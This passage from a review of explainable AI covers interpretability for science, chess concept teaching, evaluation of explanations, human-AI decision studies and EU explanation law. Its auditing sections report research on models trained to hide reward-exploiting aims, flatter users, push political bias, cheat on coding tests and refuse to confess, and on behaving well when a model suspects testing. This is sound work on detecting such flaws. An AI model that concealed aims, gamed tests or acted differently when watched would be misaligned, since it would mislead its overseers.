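Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more hopeful. In *Explainable AI*, they argue that networks that outperform experts contain rich representations of physical phenomena, and that scientists can "learn from the learners" by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning. One method they recommend is symbolic regression, which searches for the simplest equation that fits either the data or the function a network has learned. Scientists can then test the equation under new conditions, which is harder to do with a heat map.

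In one of their examples, researchers used SHAP to find the structures in a turbulent flow that mattered most to a network's predictions, then rewarded a second network for acting on those structures. The second network controlled the flow very effectively. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, drawn from SHAP, that the structures are useful to act on, but it doesn't show that the first network's steps resemble the physics.

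Vinuesa and colleagues warn that attributions can give a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to check that explanations are faithful and reflect real causal influence. With those conditions, their view is largely compatible with Oh and Jin's, though Vinuesa and colleagues expect more of the resulting hypotheses to be right. How many are right depends on whether accurate networks tend to contain the mechanisms scientists are looking for.

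The evidence that explaining a model can help explain the world is mixed. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, review several attempts to find scientific knowledge inside trained models. In language models trained on proteins, sparse autoencoders found features that match established concepts such as binding sites. These matches are encouraging, but biologists recognised the features because they already knew about binding sites. In a model trained on single cells, circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes regulate which. Such models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

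The clearest failure comes from physics. Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits, and the models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. No method, however good, could have extracted the law of gravitation from those models. Freeborn (2026) offers a way to describe such cases in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that deep learning systems often understand things, because they track real regularities well enough to predict reliably, but that their understanding is "fractured" and only weakly unified.

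Posner and colleagues conclude that developers should train models from the start to organise what they learn into reusable mechanisms. Oh and Jin's reply to the engineer only partly applies here. A general preference for reusable mechanisms assumes much less about the world than a map of the rivers does, so a model trained this way could produce a hypothesis that its developers hadn't built in, though they would still have to test it.

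### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach people something new from inside a network used AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

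AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's internal values on the preferred and rejected lines. For example, if the values are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) on the rejected one, then *v* = (0, 1, 0) works because it gives 5 against 3. (For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

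Many such lists would be useless, so the researchers kept a concept only if another program got better at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it, and only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. In one example, most players would press their attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps AlphaZero's advantage.

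Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried more puzzles. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single puzzle. Since everyone received the teaching, some of the improvement could also have come from getting used to the puzzles. The published version is more cautious than the preprint, saying that the results "suggest an improvement".

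The scores on the final puzzles are evidence that people could learn something from the examples and apply it to positions they hadn't studied. They don't test whether the concepts are true of chess, because answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, and a player who had learned to copy one of its mistakes would have scored just as well. The reason to think the moves are good is AlphaZero's playing strength, which anyone can check by counting its wins. Researchers could test the concepts by asking grandmasters to use them against strong opponents and seeing whether they win more often than similar players who hadn't learned them.

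## Usefulness: for whom and for what

If the grandmasters won more games after studying AlphaZero's concepts, the explanation would have been useful to them as players. Anyone who calls an explanation useful should be able to name the person it helps and the task it helps with, and to show that this person does the task better with the explanation than without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) expresses this as a subtraction, for people who make decisions with a model's help:

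value of an explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

Suppose a doctor reads 82 of 100 scans correctly when she sees only the model's labels, and 85 when she also sees explanations. The explanations help her read 3 more scans correctly, but they may not help a more experienced colleague who already checks whatever they point to.

Neither usefulness nor faithfulness guarantees the other in an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map helped its user even though it was wrong about which words mattered. An accurate list of the network's weights would be faithful, but it wouldn't help a clerk catch more typing mistakes on loan forms.

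### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and the real task, or part of it. Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, for example.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. Participants needn't be experts, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money.
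- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. Researchers score explanations by a formal measure, such as how few features they mention.

The tests that delete words or randomise weights belong to the last level. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that what they measure matters, or when a method is too new for such experiments or the experiments would be unethical. For the top level, they recommend comparing a program's explanations with those that people write for one another, which is a stricter test than comparing them with no explanation.

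One human-grounded test is forward simulation. Participants see an input and an explanation, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The bank's simple formula subtracts twice the debt and five points per missed payment from income, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. Someone who understands an explanation of it should predict that an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 18 and one missed payment will be refused, because she scores 9. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what would change it. Here, raising the applicant's income to 51 would get her approved.

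These tests are objective and cheap to run, but they need careful design. An explanation that ends "so the risk is too high" gives away the output, so participants could pass without learning anything about the model. Passing a test also doesn't show that people will use the model well. Someone might correctly predict that the pneumonia model will rate patients with asthma as low-risk and still send them home.

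Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to find out which simplified tasks predict success at which real tasks. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They suspected that tasks would fall into groups according to the user's time, her expertise, and whether she needs to understand one decision or the whole model. The table would be very expensive to fill in, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

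They also say that some models don't need explanations. Software that sorts letters by postal code works without human intervention, and people have tested it thoroughly enough to trust it despite its mistakes. Explanations become necessary when nobody can state the whole problem in advance, as when a bank can't list every kind of unfairness it wants to avoid. Uncertainty alone doesn't make an explanation necessary. Engineers who can't tell exactly where a missile is can still calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be.

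### Which person needs which answer

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the idea that a model is opaque only relative to somebody, because opacity is a lack of the knowledge that this person needs. He takes six roles from work by Tomsett and colleagues, who used a bank's loan system as their example, and matches them to questions at Marr's three levels:

| Role | In the bank | Main question |
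|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the data | What does the system do? |
| Executor | The employee who makes the decision | Why does it do that? |
| Examiner | A regulator | Why? |
| Data-subject | An earlier applicant whose record is in the training data | Why? |
| Decision-subject | The current applicant | Why? |
| Creator | An engineer | How does it work, and where in the hardware? |

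Zednik uses "why-question" in a special sense, for a question we answer by connecting the system's inputs and outputs to things in the world. For instance, we might say that an output of 0.794 means a high risk of default. People in four of the six roles therefore need to look at the borrowers and the economy the system learned from, rather than inside the system.

Two of Zednik's examples show that answers to the same question can differ in usefulness. Hupkes and colleagues wanted to know how some networks work out expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network might finish each bracket before moving on, in which case it should hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total and flip the signs as it goes, in which case it should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained a second network to read the values inside the first, and found that these fitted the running total better. Bau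 and colleagues looked inside networks that generate pictures of churches, found the units responsible for unwanted textures, and switched them off, which improved the pictures. Both studies explain how a network works, but only Bau and colleagues' gave engineers a way to repair one. Zednik points out that it isn't clear how anyone could use Hupkes and colleagues' method to change a network.

Zednik's matching of questions to roles does not fully fit applicants. Ruth, whom the bank refused, may want to know what income she would need to be approved. By Zednik's definitions, she is asking what the system does with different inputs, a kind of question he assigns mainly to the teller. People also change tasks without changing roles. Ruth needs a different answer if she plans to reapply next year than if she suspects discrimination.

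*Explanation for Whom?* proposes a single record of each decision that gives a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and keeps any disagreement between the answers visible. If a bank wrote a separate explanation for each audience, the explanations might conflict without anybody noticing. A single record seems sensible for a regulator who has to compare what the bank told Ruth with what its engineers found, but showing that it helps anyone do their job better would still take an experiment.

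### Do explanations improve decisions?

Early experiments found that showing people a model's weights helped them with one task and hurt them at another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and its weights were either displayed or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, a task called forward simulation, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

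In the same year, Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reported experiments with reviews and law school admission questions, using models about as accurate as the participants. People did better with a model's help, but explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation may fail because it contains nothing people can use. It is calculated from the model and the case, so it gives a doctor no new measurements of her patient. It can only draw her attention to something she would have missed, or give her information about the model that she can combine with her own knowledge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two earlier experiments. When people had to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they had to judge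 whether a text was positive or negative, explanations hardly helped, and the reanalysis suggests that this was predictable because the explanations contained little that participants didn't already know. For example, most readers can tell that "awful" is negative without having it highlighted. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps in what they know.

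Reviews of user studies don't show a consistent benefit either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes results in which people working with a model did better than the model alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over displaying the model's confidence. In a study with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well the system was performing. The review also cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that results for trust, understanding and performance often varied between studies.

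Some studies measure what people think of a system rather than what they do with it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw visual explanations rated the system's accuracy slightly higher afterwards, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Even a large increase wouldn't have shown that the explanations were useful, because people who trust a bad system more will make worse decisions.

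It is hard for explanations to help in these experiments because people and models often perform poorly together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results, estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Neither estimate isolates the effect of explanations.

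An invented example shows how the loss can arise. A model correctly labels 90 of 100 scans as "tumour" or "no tumour", and a doctor working alone gets 80 right. Working with the model, she overrules 12 of its labels. Four of those labels are wrong and eight are right, so she ends up with 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 correct. This is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone. A useful explanation would help her decide which labels to overrule. If she overruled only five, including the same four mistakes, she would get 93 right.

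As in this example, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations gained when people were better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who are better at a task can also tell more easily when the AI is wrong. But the comparison with the better of the two isn't always the relevant one. For a hospital that would never let a model decide alone, the rise from 80 to 86 matters more.

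Practice with feedback might also help, since a doctor can learn which explanations go with mistakes only if she finds out which labels were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, several of which included no explanations.

### Searching for a planted flaw

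Researchers who audit language models have a different task, which is to find out whether a model has a hidden tendency its developers should know about. To test their tools, they need models whose hidden tendencies somebody already knows. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and another group looks for the flaw without being told what it is.

In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to do whatever the program scoring its answers would reward, even things users wouldn't want, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. These three had access to the model's weights and training data, and used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a list of named features. The fourth team could only talk to the model. Because only four teams took part and the successful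 ones used several methods, the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained copies of a language model to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

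The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. The results for some of the tools were:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and forcing the model to begin its reply with chosen words, with the same sort of help | 51.6% |
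| Conversation and pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the best tools uses the model's internals. Tools that do use them helped somewhat with the easiest group of models, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made the agent slightly worse on the groups trained more effectively not to confess. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group overall, though they did help in particular cases. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts without them and eight times with them, but 15 times with text completion by a helper model.

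Sometimes a tool provided good evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. The sparse autoencoder revealed directly relevant features concerning the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have followed up on them. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent, so their figures measure how useful each tool was to that agent and may understate its value to an expert.

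Other researchers have had more success with planted secrets. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and reports that this model beat every other interpretability tool at extracting secrets, using the better of two handwritten prompts for each test. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models aims such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Sparse autoencoders found features that named the dessert, and suppressing such features eliminated the planted behaviour without affecting responses to the control prompts.

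### Behaviour that nobody planted

An invented dessert is easy to notice because nothing else in the conversation would suggest it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out surprising responses and investigate them by editing the prompt.

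For example, a user gave the model Gemma a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's output stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the mistake.

The researchers turned these experiments into a test of counterfactual simulation. A second AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the shift was at most 15. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural language autoencoder,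 which describes activations in English.

None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from three companies. Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, and his three co-authors had worked on the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious motive to find that the tools don't help.

The tools' explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A list of the concepts active in a model gives someone asking a what-if question possible causes of the behaviour, but doesn't identify which of them changed it.

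This is strong evidence against one use of these tools, but the test has limits. The agents weren't allowed to intervene on the models' activations, which is the main way to test circuits, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Anyone who can run a model can also edit the prompt and see what happens, so nobody needs an interpretability tool for this task. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that people most need such tools when no experiment can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. However, if a tool fails when we can check its answers, we have less reason to trust it on questions like these.

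Defenders of these tools often say they are for suggesting hypotheses, not confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In each case, another language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

One study trained models to explain their own behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped other models predict it. The same explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

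### Should practical tasks decide?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team had tried to detect harmful intentions in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a network's activations, did better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. The comparison is fair for this task, but training a probe requires examples, and people can collect those only if they already know what they are looking for. A dictionary of features might still reveal something that nobody had thought to look for, and auditing games are meant to test whether it does.

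Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers should choose a practical goal, find a measurable task as a proxy for it, and try the simplest method first, even if that only means asking the model. Without such a task, the paper said, researchers can too easily mistake an appealing story about a network for progress.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work on the parts of neural networks have produced little of practical value, and that we should expect this. They think large networks are probably like weather systems and brains, which are too complex to explain by listing a few components and their interactions. They would rather study patterns across a whole network and learn to control those. Their comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever have a short,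 complete account of a language model. It is a weaker objection to more modest projects, since biologists have learned a great deal about particular circuits in brains that they can't explain as a whole.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that the number of successes is growing quickly, and that he has seen several research areas go from apparent dead ends to defining the future. Some areas have done so, but plenty of apparent dead ends really were dead ends, so the recoveries are little evidence that interpretability will succeed.

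A better defence is that understanding can be worth having for its own sake. Peter Lipton suggested that people's interest in causes has outgrown its practical origins. People don't expect astronomers to justify their work by its use in navigation. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding among the reasons to want explanations, and say that no one can completely specify it as a goal. A measurable task can therefore leave out part of what a scientist wants from an explanation.

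But people who want to understand a network for its own sake need their explanations to be true, so they can't appeal to usefulness if the explanations fail tests of faithfulness. Their curiosity also doesn't give a company a reason to rely on their methods when it checks whether a model is safe. For that, the company needs evidence that auditors who use the methods find more problems than those who don't.

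### Explanations for people affected by a decision

An applicant whom a bank has refused usually wants to get a wrong decision changed. According to Zachary Lipton, contesting a decision requires an explanation with claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are.

"Your application did not meet our criteria" fails the first condition, because it gives Ruth nothing to check. "We refused you because you have missed two payments" meets it. If she can prove that she has never missed a payment, the bank can correct the entry and run the model again, which would raise her score from 0 to 10, enough for approval. If the bank has no procedure for doing this, the explanation fails the second condition. The nearest counterfactual, that the bank would have approved her if her income had been 50, gives her an income to aim for but doesn't help her find the mistake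 about her payments.

Ruth can check claims about her payments but not claims about the model. If the bank says it refused her because of missed payments when the model relied on her postcode, she would need someone with access to the model to find out. The explanation she receives therefore has to be faithful as well as useful, and someone other than the bank has to be able to verify that it is faithful.

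European law has moved some way towards this. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but in 2019 Zednik wrote that it was unclear what "logic" meant. The EU Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed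 information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

The word "actually" makes this partly a requirement of faithfulness, and the rule about trade secrets gives an outsider a chance to check whether it is met. The suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same difficulty, since many changes are possible and somebody has to choose which to mention.

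Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could do this without explaining much about how the model works, for instance by saying that an employee refused the loan mainly because the system gave it a high risk score. Ruth would then know whom to complain to, but not which entry on her form to dispute. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the court's stricter standard still matters.

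### Can other methods meet the same aims?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people shouldn't treat interpretability as a requirement in itself. In her paper *Against Interpretability*, which Pedeferri (2021) summarizes under the same title, she holds that the concept is unclear and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness or reliability. An account of what caused an output also doesn't justify it, just as describing someone's neurons firing doesn't give a reason for their answer. Krishnan recommends that people focus on those ends and remain open to other ways of achieving them. She doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

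Her argument works well for reliability when researchers can test a model under the conditions in which people will use it. Software that sorts letters needs a low error rate, and explaining how it works would add little. Her argument is harder to apply to fairness. A bank can compare refusal rates between groups without examining how the model works, and even *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), which calls for more research on interpretability, acknowledges that measures of bias and fairness serve many of the ethical aims behind that research. But such a comparison covers only the groups that somebody thought to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about problems that nobody can fully state in advance applies here, because a person who reads an explanation may notice a kind of unfairness that nobody had thought to check for.

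Some of the alternatives are also explanations. Suppose the bank suspects that its model relies on postcodes, so it changes the postcode on 1,000 old applications and finds that 200 outputs change. An engineer might call this a fairness test, and nobody has looked inside the model. On Woodward's account it is also an explanation, because it shows how the output depends on the postcode. Krishnan could accept this, since she objects to making interpretation the goal, but it means her argument counts more against insisting on transparency than against asking for explanations.

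Her proposal is least convincing when the aim is to let people contest decisions. A model can be accurate on average and treat every group equally but still refuse Ruth because of two missed payments that were someone else's, and she couldn't discover that error from averages. The bank could pay an independent reviewer to check every refusal, and many applicants might prefer that to an explanation they would have to act on themselves. But to decide which entries to check first, the reviewer would need to know which ones caused the refusal.
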